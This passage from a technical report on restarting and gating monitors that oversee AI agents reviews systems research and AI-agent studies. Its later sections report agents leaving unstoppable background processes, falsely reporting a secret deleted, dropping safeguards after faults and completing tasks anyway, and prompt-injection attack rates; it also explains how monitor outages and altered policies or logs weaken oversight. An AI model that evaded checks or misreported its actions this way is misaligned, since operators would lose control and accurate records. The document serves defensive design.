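Such reports catch only misbehaviour that other components can recognise. Sousa and colleagues acknowledge that perfect detection of Byzantine failures is impossible in general, because what counts as malicious depends on what the application is supposed to do.

### What to save and what to lose

Even when a failure is detected promptly, a restart works only if the new process starts from a good state. In *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery*, Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000) asked whether an operating system could hide failures completely by saving a program's state and restoring it after a crash, without help from the programmer. They found that doing so requires meeting two conditions, which can conflict.

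The first, Save-work, concerns events whose outcome may differ on a second run, such as reading the clock or receiving a message. The program must save the outcome of such an event before it influences anything the outside world can see. The paper's example is a program that flips a coin and announces the result. If it announces heads, crashes, and then flips again after the restart and announces tails, it has produced a pair of announcements that no correct run would produce.

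A monitor that uses a language model has the same problem, because the model may answer differently when asked again. If the monitor approves a command, crashes and then refuses the same command, the gate has two contradictory verdicts. Save-work requires the monitor to save its verdict before sending it. Lowell and colleagues proved that this condition is both necessary and sufficient when a failure simply stops the program. (A process must also save such outcomes before it, or another process that depends on them, saves its own state.)

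Often a bug corrupts the program's memory before the crash. For these cases, there is a second condition, Lose-work, under which the program must not save its state on a dangerous path. Roughly, a path is dangerous if every way forward leads to a crash, or if avoiding the crash depends on something unlikely to change on a retry. Lowell and colleagues count message arrival order and process scheduling as likely to change. User input and free disk space usually stay the same. For a monitor, a command that the agent resubmits is like user input.

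The conflict arises when events happen in this order:

1. The monitor receives an answer from its language model. On another run, the answer might have been different.
2. The answer triggers a bug that corrupts the monitor's memory.
3. The monitor sends its verdict to the gate.
4. The monitor crashes because of the corruption.

Save-work requires a save between steps 1 and 3, but Lose-work forbids one between steps 1 and 4. If the system saves the whole memory just before step 3, it saves the corruption too, and each new monitor crashes in the same way. A save between steps 1 and 2 also fails, because the saved answer triggers the bug again.

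Lowell and colleagues then measured how much Save-work slowed programs and how often the conflict occurred. They ran a text editor, a chip-design tool, a multiplayer game and a distributed simulation. With memory that survives crashes, every program could satisfy Save-work with an overhead of 0–12%. With an ordinary disk, the editor and the design tool slowed by 12% and 27%, the game dropped from 15 frames a second to 9, and the simulation became impractically slow.

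To study the conflict, they inserted programming errors into the editor and a database, and collected about 50 crashes for each of seven kinds of error. In 37% of the editor's crashes and 33% of the database's, the program had saved its state after the error took effect, and in those cases recovery failed. The rate varied greatly with the kind of error. It was 83% for the editor and 92% for the database when the error corrupted data in the heap, the memory a program allocates as it runs. It was 4% and 6% when the program failed to initialise a variable.

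These errors were of a kind that might not recur. Bug reports for other programs suggested that only 5–15% of real bugs are like this, and this sort of recovery cannot work for a deterministic bug. Combining the figures, Lowell and colleagues estimated that the two conditions conflict in about 90% of application crashes. They call the extrapolation "somewhat questionable", and it rests on two programs, artificial errors and other programs' bug records. The conflict itself follows from logic and doesn't depend on the 90% estimate.

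Operating system crashes were much easier to recover from. Over about 350 crashes per program, recovery failed 15% of the time for the editor and 3% for the database, because many of these crashes stopped the machine before any damage reached the program. This suggests that a monitor has a good chance of recovering from the sudden loss of its host, provided its saved state survives, but a much lower chance of recovering from its own bugs.

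The study's practical advice is to crash early and save little. A program should check its data for corruption often, especially just before each save. It should also avoid saving anything it can recompute. The crash-only monitor described earlier already does this. An operating system can't choose what to save for an arbitrary program because it has no information about which data matter, so Lowell and colleagues concluded that recovery from such bugs needs the application's help.

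A program that records every uncertain outcome and replays the record exactly satisfies Save-work with no other saves, but the replay also repeats the crash. An agent harness that rebuilds its context from a complete session log has the same weakness. The log should keep everything for investigators, but the restarted process should load only what it needs.

### Restarting without waiting for a failure

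A component that an attacker controls may never crash, and it may behave correctly until the attacker needs it to misbehave. Castro and Liskov therefore restart components on a schedule, even when nothing seems wrong, a technique called proactive recovery. Their system, published in 2000, was the first to apply it to copies of a service that may suffer Byzantine failures.

The service runs as 3f + 1 copies, or replicas, of which up to f may be faulty. A client accepts a result when f + 1 replicas have returned it, because at least one of them must be correct. With four replicas, one may be faulty and two matching answers are enough. Earlier systems of this type were safe only if fewer than a third of the replicas became faulty during the system's whole life, so an attacker could defeat a four-replica system by taking over one replica this month and another the next. With proactive recovery,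 that condition has to hold only within a limited window, however many replicas become faulty over the years.

Each recovery has four main steps:

1. A hardware timer interrupts the replica and hands control to a small program in read-only memory.
2. The program saves the replica's data and reboots it with clean software from a write-protected disk.
3. The replica replaces its cryptographic keys, so that an attacker who has copied the old ones can't impersonate it.
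4. It compares its data with the other replicas' and replaces whatever is corrupt or out of date.

The replica keeps answering requests while it checks its data after the reboot, because it may have been healthy all along, and taking it out of service could then leave too few correct replicas. The replicas also take turns, so that no more than f recover at once.

In tests with four replicas of a file server, a recovery took 43 seconds with a small set of files, mostly for the reboot, and 144 seconds with a larger set, mostly for checking the data. The window, which is the time between scheduled recoveries plus twice the time between key changes, was 4 minutes with the small set and 10.5 minutes with the larger one. Castro and Liskov simulated the reboots and the special hardware, so the times are estimates for a real installation.

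A gate could use four replicated monitors in the same way. But the method requires healthy replicas to give identical answers to identical requests, and monitors based on language models may not, so two could approve a command while two refuse it. The gate would need a stricter rule, such as three approvals out of four, which ensures that at least two healthy monitors have approved. Copies of one model also share its errors of judgement, which restarting doesn't fix.

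### Why the recovery timer needs protection

Proactive recovery depends on a limit to how many replicas can fail within the window. Castro and Liskov call this an unavoidable assumption about timing, and they note that an attacker may lengthen the window by overloading the system. Their replicas time each recovery and alert an administrator if it takes too long.

Sousa and colleagues proved in 2006 that an asynchronous system can't guarantee such a limit. They call a system exhaustion-safe if it never runs out of a resource it depends on, such as correct replicas. For any run, let T_exec be how long the system runs and T_exh how long it takes for more than f replicas to fail. The system is exhaustion-safe if and only if

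T_exec < T_exh in every run

The proof assumes that T_exh has a maximum, as it will if attackers have enough time. To be exhaustion-safe, a system must then always keep T_exec below that maximum. But an asynchronous system has no upper limit on how long it runs, so a run could last too long. The same argument applies to a system with dependable timing that is meant to run indefinitely, as control infrastructure usually is. Many systems that aren't exhaustion-safe still work for years, but they have no guarantee, which matters more when somebody is trying to make them fail.

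Regular restarts don't reliably reset the count of failed replicas in a fully asynchronous system, because nothing ensures that they happen on time. A replica under an attacker's control can delay its own recovery while more replicas fail.

The remedy proposed by Sousa and colleagues is to split the system in two. The main part does the ordinary work and may be slow, unpredictable and open to attack. A small, protected part triggers and carries out the recoveries. It has dependable timing and its own secure network, and it runs on separate hardware or behind a barrier that the main part can't cross. Let T_P be the longest time between the starts of successive recoveries, T_D the longest time a recovery takes, and T_π the largest difference between the replicas' starting times. Let T_min be the shortest time in which more than f replicas could fail. The system is exhaustion-safe if

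T_P + T_D + T_π < T_min

Like the criterion for irreversible harm, this requires that putting things right take less time than the damage takes to occur. It assumes that the protected part doesn't fail and that a recovery removes the fault.

In later work, Sousa and colleagues built a firewall on this plan. It resembles a gate for agents because several replicas check each message, and the protected part signs it only if enough of them approve. Of the four replicas, one could be faulty while another was recovering. Recovery took up to 146 seconds, mostly spent copying and starting a clean disk image. Each replica restarted every 20 minutes, which left an attacker at most 22.5 minutes to take over a second one.

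They also tested a replica under an attacker's control that disrupts the network. With scheduled recovery alone, the firewall's throughput fell to about half until that replica's scheduled recovery about four minutes later. When the other replicas could report the fault and trigger an early recovery, throughput dropped for only one second. Scheduled restarts are still necessary for undetected faults. The prototype showed that the design is workable, but it didn't fully meet the theorem's assumptions because it only approximated dependable timing, by giving the protected part priority on an ordinary virtual-machine system.

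In an agent's control infrastructure, the protected part corresponds to a timer and a reset mechanism that run outside the agent's host and use credentials that neither the agent nor the monitor holds. They can be very small, since they only have to restart machines from clean images at fixed times.

T_min is the weak point because nobody can measure how quickly an unknown attacker could take over a second replica. An agent that takes two actions a second can take 2,700 in 22.5 minutes. A restart also removes an intruder but not the flaw that let it in. If all the replicas share that flaw, the intruder may take over another within seconds of the first, which is too fast for any practical restart schedule. Sousa and colleagues therefore run the replicas on different operating systems with different passwords, and a recovering replica can start from a different image than before.

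## Experiments on restarting servers and physical controllers

Researchers have tested fast restarts on web servers with accidental faults and on controllers of physical machines, where an attacker might have taken over the controller's software. The server experiments measured how much service fast restarts preserved. The controller experiments are more like the oversight of AI agents, because the restarts had to prevent physical damage even while an attacker controlled the software.

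### Restarting one component instead of the whole server

A microreboot restarts one small component of a program while the rest keeps running. In *Microreboot*, Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues (2004) tested the technique on eBid, an auction site that imitates eBay and runs on the JBoss application server. They had rebuilt the site as crash-only software, with long-term data in a database and each visitor's session data in a separate store. A program simulated 500 clients who browsed, searched and bid, with an average pause of seven seconds between clicks.

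Two detectors checked the site's responses. The simpler one flagged network errors, error codes, words such as "exception" in a page, and oddities such as a login prompt for a user who had already logged in. The other also sent each request to a healthy copy of the site and flagged any difference between the two responses. Only the second detector could catch the site silently changing the amount of a bid.

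A recovery manager kept a score for each component and raised it whenever a failed request had passed through that component. Once a score reached a set threshold, the manager tried the cheapest restart first and moved to a larger one only if the failures continued:

| Part restarted | Average time |
|---|---|
| A single component | 0.4–0.6 seconds |
| A group of five components that depend on each other | 0.8 seconds |
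| The web front end | 1.0 second |
| The whole eBid application | 7.7 seconds |
| The server process | 19.1 seconds |

If restarting the server process didn't help, the manager rebooted the operating system, then called a person. To avoid endless restarts, it also called a person when the same failures kept returning.

In the main test, Candea and colleagues injected three faults, ten minutes apart. When they restarted the whole server process to recover, 11,752 requests failed, compared with 233 when they used microreboots, a 98% reduction.

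Speed explains only part of the difference. Visitors could still use the rest of the site during a microreboot, whereas a process restart took the whole site down. The process restart also erased the session store, which ran inside the same process, so some requests kept failing after the server was back. A session store on other machines would have survived, so this set-up somewhat overstates the advantage of microreboots. Candea and colleagues also built such a store, and it raised the average response time by 70–90%, to about 28 milliseconds.

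False alarms do less harm when restarts are less disruptive. A microreboot caused 78 failed requests on average and a process restart caused 3,917, so 50 microreboots, 49 of them needless, caused slightly fewer failures than a single process restart. These figures support Fox's advice to restart on mere suspicion, at least for a monitor whose gate fails closed.

Another result is less useful for oversight. With microreboots, the detector could take 53 seconds to notice a failure and the site would still lose fewer requests than with instant detection and a process restart. That is a reason for an auction site to accept slow detection, but if a gate that reviews an agent's actions fails open, the same delay would let actions through unreviewed for nearly a minute.

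Candea and colleagues also hid some restarts from users by having their browsers retry after two seconds. Across four components, this cut the visible failures from 94 to 48. Delaying each restart by 200 milliseconds as well, to let requests in progress finish, cut them to nine. A gate can safely use the same retries, but the delay would be a mistake for a monitor, because it lets a component that may be corrupt issue a few more verdicts.

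### Wrong data outlasts the restart

The experiment covered 26 kinds of fault, including deadlocks, memory leaks and corrupted data. Nineteen needed at most a restart of a component or the web front end. The other seven included memory leaks outside the application and damage to the database. Candea and colleagues found no systematic study of faults in such systems, so they chose the faults on the advice of industry engineers. Their claim that microreboots cure most real failures therefore depends on that advice.

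The results for corrupted data matter most for a monitor. The researchers corrupted each item in three ways. They deleted the value (null), replaced it with an impossible one, such as a user number higher than any in use (invalid), or replaced it with a plausible but incorrect one, such as another user's number (wrong). The table gives the worst outcome for each:

| Corrupted data | Null or invalid value | Wrong value |
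|---|---|---|
| Keys for new database records | Restart was enough | Restart and manual repair |
| Directory of component names | Restart was enough | Restart was enough |
| Table of transaction settings | Restart was enough | Restart and manual repair |
| A component's own attributes | No restart needed | Restart and manual repair |
| Session store | Restart was enough | Restart and manual repair |

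A null or invalid value usually causes an error the first time the program uses it, before it does much harm. With a wrong value, the program keeps working and can write incorrect records to the database. A restart gets the site running again but leaves those records in place, and restarting the whole server process was no better than a microreboot. Candea and colleagues call getting the site running again "resuscitation" and use "recovery" only when the data are also correct.

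An altered policy is a wrong value in this sense. Suppose a monitor's policy file forbids changes to a payroll folder, and someone deletes that line by mistake or an agent removes it. The monitor still loads the file without an error and returns well-formed verdicts, before and after a restart.

A better test, modeled on the comparison detector, could use a second monitor with a policy from a separate source. It would judge a sample of the same requests, and any disagreement would raise an alarm. The session store on separate machines instead kept a checksum, a short number computed from the data, with each item and automatically discarded any item that no longer matched. A checksum works against accidental damage, but the policy needs a digital signature made with a key that the agent can't reach to protect it against deliberate changes.

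Restoring the policy doesn't undo actions the monitor may have approved under the altered version. Someone has to find those actions in the log and reverse them where possible, which they can't do reliably if the log has also changed. Recovering from a bad policy therefore requires a log that agents can't alter, and restarting the monitor doesn't provide one.

Candea and colleagues point out a related drawback of crash-only design, which is that a restart cleans up less when a program keeps more of its data outside its components. The crash-only monitor described earlier keeps its policy, queue and log outside its components, so a restart clears little more than unfinished analysis.

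### Restarting a controller that may be hostile

An embedded controller is a small computer that runs a machine, such as a heating system or a drone. In *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017) designed one that keeps its machine safe even if an attacker controls all of its ordinary software. They assume that the attacker comes in through an external connection and can't touch the hardware, and that the sensors themselves report correctly.

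The controller repeats this cycle:

1. A separate timer chip sends a signal to the controller's restart pin. The controller restarts and loads clean software from memory that nobody can change while the system is running.
2. The network and all other external connections stay off, so no attacker can get in.
3. A safety controller takes over the machine. It is a simple program that keeps the machine within its limits and does nothing towards its normal task.
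4. At the same time, another program works out how long the machine would stay safe if an attacker took control, and sets the timer accordingly. The timer accepts one setting per cycle and ignores any other until it has expired.
5. The external connections come back on and the main controller resumes the normal task. From here on, the design assumes that an attacker may be in charge.
6. The timer expires and the cycle starts again.

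The timer's refusal to accept a second setting matters because an attacker who could postpone the restart would have unlimited time.

### Choosing the time of the next restart

The machine's state is a list of measurements, such as height, angle and speed, and S is the set of permitted states. In some permitted states, the machine can no longer avoid leaving S, as when a helicopter is just above the ground and falling fast. The recoverable states, R, are those from which the safety controller can keep the machine in S for ever.

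To find R, the designers approximate the machine with linear equations and define a function V(x) = xᵀPx, where x is the state and P is a matrix of constants. V measures roughly how far the machine is from its resting point. They choose the safety controller and P together so that V always falls while the safety controller controls the machine, and so that every state with V(x) < 1 is permitted. If V starts below 1, it then stays below 1, so the states with V(x) < 1 can serve as R.

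Let δ be the time until the next restart, T_r the time the restart takes, and T_α a period allowed for the safety controller to recover the machine. Abdi and colleagues proved that a restart after δ is safe under three conditions:

- Whatever commands the attacker gives, the machine stays in S for δ + T_r.
- From every state it could be in by then, the safety controller keeps it in S for a further T_α.
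- At the end of T_α, the machine is in R.

The controller checks these conditions by calculating every state the machine could reach with any possible motor or heater command. The calculation overestimates the set of reachable states, so its errors are on the safe side as long as the equations describe the machine well. The program tries one value of δ, then a longer or shorter one depending on the result. If it finds no safe value, the machine is too close to its limits, so the safety controller keeps control and moves the machine away from them before the program tries again.

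### A helicopter and a warehouse

In *Preserving Physical Safety Under Cyber Attacks*, Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested the design on a real laboratory helicopter fixed to a stand and on a simulated warehouse. They also built a version that rarely restarts. It uses TrustZone, a feature of some processors that keeps a protected area separate from the ordinary software. At the set time, the protected area interrupts the ordinary software and runs the safety controller.

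| | Helicopter | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rule | The fans must not hit the surface below | The room must stay between 20 and 30 °C |
| Longest time it stays safe under attack | 1.23 seconds | 6,235 seconds |
| Restart time | 0.39 seconds | 0.39 seconds |
| Main controller available, with restarts | 51.2% of the time | 99.9% |
| Main controller available, with TrustZone | 85.1% | 99.9% |

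The helicopter has to stay safe until the restart finishes, so even from the helicopter's best position, the main controller can run for at most 1.23 − 0.39 = 0.84 seconds before the next restart begins. The warehouse has about an hour and three quarters, so restarts hardly interrupt it. The 2017 paper reported a higher availability for the helicopter, 64.3%, because it gave more weight to the states in which the helicopter usually operates.

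In the hardest test, a hostile program took over in every cycle as soon as the external connections came on, and tried to crash the helicopter. The helicopter stayed safe, in the previous section's terms, because it never hit the surface. But it lost liveness, making no progress on its task because the controller spent nearly all its time restarting or stabilising the helicopter.

TrustZone switches between the two areas in under 12 microseconds, which made the helicopter's range of usable states 234% larger than with restarts. But switching doesn't remove hostile software from the ordinary area. Abdi and colleagues therefore add occasional restarts, but only when the machine is far enough from its limits to get through one. This version relies on prevention for safety and uses recovery to resume the normal task.

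Neither version protects stored data, and Abdi and colleagues exclude attacks that steal secrets. The safety controller also has to work from current measurements alone, because each restart erases its memory.

### When regular restarts make things worse

Calculating a safe restart time isn't always practical, so Abdi and colleagues also examined restarts at fixed intervals. Let P(t) be the probability that an attack on a system without restarts has caused damage by time t. Suppose the system restarts every δ and the attacker has to begin again each time. After k intervals, the probability of damage is

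1 − (1 − P(δ))ᵏ

If an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding within one interval, the chance of at least one success in 100 intervals is about 63%. Only the part of P within one interval matters, because a restart interrupts any attack that takes longer. Restarts therefore help most against attacks that need a long time to prepare.

Restarts can also do harm. In one of the paper's examples, attacks tend to succeed either soon after the start or much later. Restarting every 20 time units made damage more likely between about 100 and 380 units, because each restart brought back the risky early period. A monitor could have the same problem if, for example, it accepts requests before it has finished loading its policy. Restarting it every few minutes would then create more opportunities for attack than it removed.

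### Resets every second or less

*FIRED* (Arroyo, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2017) went further and reset controllers as often as the machine could tolerate. Each reset also changes something about the software, such as the path it takes through its code, so that an attacker can't just repeat an attack that worked before. The later *YOLO* system also resets the controller and changes its software, typically every few seconds.

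A motorcycle engine's controller took 20 milliseconds to restart, and the engine tolerated a reset every 125 milliseconds. The controller of a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, normally took 1.5 seconds to reboot, and the drone often crashed. Restoring a copy of the controller's memory, saved just after start-up, took only three milliseconds at each reset. With this method, the drone flew about as steadily as it did without resets when they were more than a second apart, but it began to wobble at shorter intervals.

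Abdi and colleagues object that the intervals in *FIRED* have no guarantee because they come from trials rather than from a calculation. The trials do show how much the length of the outage matters, since the same drone crashed with an outage of 1.5 seconds and flew normally with one of 3 milliseconds.

Frequent resets can also stop a controller from keeping a log. On the hardware in these tests, rewriting the smallest block of permanent memory took about two thirds of a second. Resetting more often than that prevents an attacker from leaving anything in permanent memory, but it also interrupts legitimate log entries. *FIRED* suggests a special write-only device for logs. Frequently restarting a monitor causes a similar problem, which keeping the log on another machine avoids.

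### The safety margin has to grow back

A machine that survives one outage may not survive the next. In *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint*, Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues (2022) calculated how long a system can spend in each condition, such as corrupted or restarting, and still be safe. They treated "unsafe" as a condition the system can't leave, consistent with the definition of a safety property.

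In the simplest case, a machine has a safety margin c when an attack begins, and the attack and restart together take time η. The machine stays safe if its margin can't shrink faster than c/η. The controller then has to rebuild the margin within time τ, and the next attack must not begin until η + τ after the previous one began.

Suppose a car has eight metres to spare behind the car in front, and hostile commands can close the gap by two metres a second. The car can survive an attack and restart that together last four seconds. If the controller then reopens the gap by one metre a second, it needs eight seconds to restore the full margin, so the car can survive such an attack every 12 seconds. If the attacks come every ten seconds, the car has only six metres to spare when the second one begins, and it crashes.

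Al Maruf and colleagues simulated a car with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. They found that the controller could alternate between half a second on and half a second off, and the car would stay safe even if the controller was hostile whenever it was on. Friction and air resistance slowed the car while the controller was off, whereas a quadcopter would fall. The simulation was simple, but it illustrates that a restart's safety depends on what the system does while the controller is off.

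### Why the guarantees hold for machines

These guarantees depend on two things. One is inertia, the resistance of physical things to sudden change. A warehouse can't heat up in a second, even with a hostile controller, so a restart can finish before the harm occurs, as the time-to-harm criterion requires.

The other is prevention, which means the attacker can't reset the timer, change the stored software or get in while the external connections are off. Without these protections, inertia would only postpone the damage. Proactive recovery of replicas relies on a similar protected timer, and an operator can build one for an AI agent too.

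Inertia is harder to reproduce. *FIRED* states that ordinary computer systems have none, so they can't survive frequent resets without help from something else, such as a sender that repeats lost messages.

### Digital actions and artificial inertia

Deleting a database or publishing a password takes a fraction of a second, and data doesn't have to pass through a series of safer states first, as a physical system does. In the helicopter experiment, an attacker couldn't crash the helicopter in the 0.84 seconds between restarts but might well have copied a secret from its controller. Abdi and colleagues offer no guarantee against such copying.

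Some digital harm builds up gradually. A runaway process takes time to fill a large disk, and an agent that rents too many cloud servers adds to the bill by the hour. A monitor that restarts within seconds can catch these problems in time.

For other actions, an operator can create inertia by limiting how fast an agent may act. Suppose a payment service accepts at most one refund per minute from an agent, each of up to €10. If the monitor is down for six seconds, at most one refund goes out unreviewed, and a five-minute outage can cost about €50. A limit of €600 an hour allows the same total but doesn't protect against short outages, because the agent could spend all of it in the first second.

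The payment service has to enforce this limit itself, because an agent may be able to change a limit on its own host. Artificial inertia is therefore a form of prevention that the recovery depends on.

A car can regain its safety distance after an outage, but the operator also doesn't get lost money back. If the monitor fails for six seconds on 100 separate occasions, the agent could issue 100 unreviewed refunds, worth up to €1,000 in total, even though each outage was harmless on its own. The operator needs a cap on the total as well, or a rule that stops the agent after a few outages until a person has reviewed what happened.

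Another advantage of restarted controllers over monitors is that they can measure the temperature or height again and continue from there. A restarted monitor needs the log of the agent's actions, because the current state of a mailbox doesn't show which messages the agent has sent and deleted. The log is especially important for a monitor that looks for patterns across many actions, such as a series of small transfers to the same account.

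Abdi and colleagues' way of choosing when to restart might still be useful for agents. Their controller runs longer between restarts the farther the machine is from danger. An agent's lease could similarly last ten minutes while the agent can only read a test folder, and two seconds once it can write to a customer database.

Calculating what the agent could do before the lease ends is difficult. The equations for a warehouse cover every possible heater command. For an agent, the calculation would have to cover every action its permissions allow, including indirect ones, such as starting a job on another service that has wider permissions. If the operator overlooks one of these, the lease will be too long. A network that blocks everything except a short list of known services makes the calculation more manageable, because it leaves fewer actions to consider.

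## Experiments on recovery and gating in AI agents

A background process is easy to miss in such a calculation because it can keep running after the agent that started it has finished its task. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave, and agents started several such processes in response to simple requests. The agents ran on virtual machines under OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. They could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights, and could edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions.

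### Processes that nobody stops

One researcher made four requests meant to draw agents into endless activity:

1. Check the file system until nothing has changed. The agent checked at growing intervals and stopped after about three minutes.
2. Write the time of each check into a file, and watch whether that file goes out of date. The agent started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to watch it. Neither had a condition for stopping. The agent then reported that the setup was complete.
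3. Compare notes with another agent. The other agent mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, and ended the conversation after about six minutes.
4. Reply to everything another agent posts, with a follow-up question. The two agents exchanged messages for at least nine days, and one of them scheduled a recurring job to look for new messages indefinitely.

After the second request, the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files. The agent correctly answered that resources would be wasted and the processes would be hard to stop later. It left the two scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

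None of this used many resources. The nine-day conversation came to about 60,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes), or less than 7,000 a day. But leftover processes add up, and restarting the agent's session may not end them. A supervisor that restarts a session several times could leave several sets of scripts running, each using memory and process-table entries that a monitor on the same host may need. Rebuilding the sandbox from a clean image removes these processes, and a process limit restricts how many can accumulate.

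Storage filled up quickly when one researcher tested two agents. She asked them to remember all their conversations with her, and each kept a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent e-mails with attachments of about 10 MB, and the mail server stopped working after a little more than ten of them. The agents did not warn their owner.

In another case, a researcher pressed an agent to delete an e-mail containing a secret, but the agent had no tool to do so. With her approval, it erased its own mail configuration instead and reported that the secret was gone. The e-mail was still on the provider's server, and the agent's owner had to set up the mail program again. Anyone using the agent's report to repair the damage would have had false information, so a recovery log has to record the actual effects of an agent's actions.

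The researchers were looking for single counterexamples, and several of the requests were designed to cause trouble. The study shows that an agent can burden its host without being instructed to, but it does not estimate how often such failures occur, which operators would need for planning.

### A log written before each action

When an agent crashes partway through a task, its replacement has to find out what has already happened. Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, describe a system built at Meta in which every intended action goes into a shared log before it runs. Four components read the log and add to it:

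1. The driver calls the model and writes down the action it proposes.
2. One or more voters check the proposal and record their votes.
3. The decider applies a voting rule and records an approval or a refusal.
4. The executor carries out approved actions and records the results.

In this report's terms, the voters are monitors, and the decider and executor together form the gate. Each component may write only certain types of entry. The executor runs code written by the model, so it is not allowed to write votes or approvals.

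The driver, voters and decider recover much like crash-only software. Each loads a saved copy of its state and reads the rest of the log. The log includes the model's answers, so a new driver can rebuild the conversation exactly without calling the model again. The new driver starts by recording that it is now the active driver. The other components then ignore any later proposals from the old driver, in case it was only slow and resumes after its replacement has started.

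The executor is harder to replace, because it may have crashed halfway through a command that changes outside systems. A new executor records that it has restarted and does not repeat the command. The model then proposes commands to inspect the environment, and after that to finish or reverse the interrupted action. These commands need approval like any others. Only one action can be in progress at a time, so at most one has an uncertain outcome.

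When an approval had no recorded result, the crash-only monitor described earlier relied on a person or a check with the outside service to find out what had happened. LogAct gives that job to a language model, and Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee it will restore the system to a clean state.

They considered several older methods first, including checkpoints, which are saved copies of a system's state. A checkpoint works well for a coding agent confined to one sandbox. Their counterexample is an agent that mistakenly starts deleting a live service together with its databases and performance records. Restoring the agent's machine doesn't bring those back, and restoring the shared systems might mean stopping everyone else who uses them. The methods compare as follows:

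| Method | What it restores | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint of the agent's machine | Files and memory as they were at the last save | Changes the agent has made to outside services since then |
| Database-style log | Transactions with a defined way to undo or repeat them | Arbitrary commands, which have no such definition |
| Durable workflow, which records the result of each step and replays it | Progress through steps that a programmer laid out in advance | Steps that the model chooses as it goes |
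| LogAct | The record of all actions, plus the model's attempt to finish or reverse the last one | Whatever the model misjudges or can't reverse |

### One recovery, with the votes switched off

To test recovery, Balakrishnan and colleagues had an agent compute a checksum for each of 2,000 folders on a network drive. The task normally took one to two minutes. They repeated it until a run, the eighth, exceeded a three-minute limit, then killed that agent and started another. They told the new agent to read the old one's log, avoid repeating work and fix any obvious cause of slowness.

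The new agent counted 1,184 finished folders in the output file. It found that the old agent's code listed and sorted every file in a folder before processing any, which is slow over a network. After about 31 seconds of reading, planning and testing, it processed the remaining 816 folders in 0.36 seconds.

This is a good demonstration, but it is one run of an easy case. The case was easy because the output file showed exactly how far the old agent had got, and because repeating a checksum, unlike repeating a payment, is harmless.

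The test also used a setting in which the decider approves every action without waiting for votes. Under a voting rule that requires approval, LogAct fails closed, because no action runs until a vote arrives. In the test, the log still recorded every action, but nothing checked the actions. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether an agent can recover while a gate is active.

A separate experiment did use the voters. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which planted text, for example in an e-mail, tries to make an agent do something its user did not ask for. Balakrishnan and colleagues ran it with a model from 2024:

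| Voters | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 81.4% | 6.7 seconds |
| Fixed rules | 1.4% | 49.5% | 10.6 seconds |
| Fixed rules, plus a model that can overrule a refusal | 1.4% | 78.4% | 12.2 seconds |

The remaining attacks involved no action, so the voters had nothing to block. The 1.4% figure overstates how well the voters work, because a language model wrote the rules after seeing the same agent's runs on this benchmark. A newer model resisted every attack without any voters.

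The arrangement of the voters is more useful than the exact figures. The second voter can only turn a refusal into an approval. If it crashes, the rules' refusals stand, so an outage blocks some ordinary work but lets no extra action through. By these figures, completed tasks would fall from 78.4% to 49.5% while the model was down.

### Recovery that leaves out a safeguard

After a failure, LogAct's agent continues its old plan. Agents often make a new plan instead, and it may omit a check that the old one included. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with three kinds of task, each with its own safeguard. The agent had to keep a copy of the original before changing a file, scan the contents and confirm that it had permission before uploading a file, and validate its access before querying a database.

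The experiment tested seven models on 12 tasks, for a total of 756 runs. Some runs had no faults, some had random ones, and in the rest the safeguard temporarily failed. The researchers judged each run by what had happened to the files, uploads and databases, and ignored the agent's own report.

| Condition | Runs with an action that lacked its safeguard | Runs in which the agent dropped the safeguard after a fault |
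|---|---|---|
| No faults | 33.5% | – |
| Random faults | 37.2% | 3.6% |
| Faults in the safeguard | 49.4% | 16.5% |

A third of the runs lacked a safeguard even when everything worked, so failed recovery explains only part of the problem. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a safeguard after a fault, but in 25 of its 36 runs with a failing safeguard, it had skipped the safeguard from the start. DeepSeek Flash kept every safeguard in all 36 of its runs.

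The agent still completed the task in 39 of the 50 runs where a fault led it to drop a safeguard. An operator who checked only whether the task was completed would have counted those 39 runs as successful recoveries.

Clearer error messages did not reliably help. In a further 1,296 runs with four models, Ma and colleagues varied how many times the safeguard failed and how it reported the failure. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the safeguard in 7 of 36 runs after one failure and in 20 of 36 after three. Qwen Plus showed no such pattern. In 68 runs, agents took an unprotected action after a verification tool had correctly reported that the protection was missing.

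A monitor that the agent has to call has the same weakness. If it crashes and returns an error for six seconds while it restarts, the agent may do the task another way in that time, leaving the recovered monitor with nothing to check.

### Keeping the requirement outside the plan

Ma and colleagues' remedy, ARGUS, attaches each safeguard to the action's effect. Under the operator's rules, for example, no upload may take effect without a valid scan, whichever tool performs the upload. A scan is valid only for the exact contents and destination it covered, so editing the file afterwards invalidates the scan.

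ARGUS works in three steps:

1. It keeps a list of requirements that the agent can't change, and records which of them have been met. When a safeguard fails, its requirement stays on the list.
2. If the agent submits a new plan, ARGUS tries it out on copies of the files. A plan that copies a file before changing it passes. A plan that makes the copy afterwards fails, although it contains the same two operations.
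3. Immediately before each real action, ARGUS checks the requirements again, in case something has changed since the plan passed.

The experiment tested four models under three arrangements: no enforcement, blocking alone, and blocking with advice on how to meet the requirement. In half the runs, a safeguard's first three calls failed. Of the 864 runs, 97 lost a protection, and all 97 were runs without enforcement.

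There were no losses in the 576 enforced runs, as expected when the only path goes through a gate, which the paper notes. The gate's guarantee covers only operations that pass through it. Comparing blocking alone with blocking plus advice is more informative. Under faults, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with advice. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. The advice had less effect on Qwen Plus, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was already close to perfect with blocking alone.

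A gate that reports which requirement is missing may therefore reduce the drawbacks of failing closed. The agents rarely used the trial runs on copies, with only 23 plans accepted in the whole experiment, so most of the benefit probably came from the advice.

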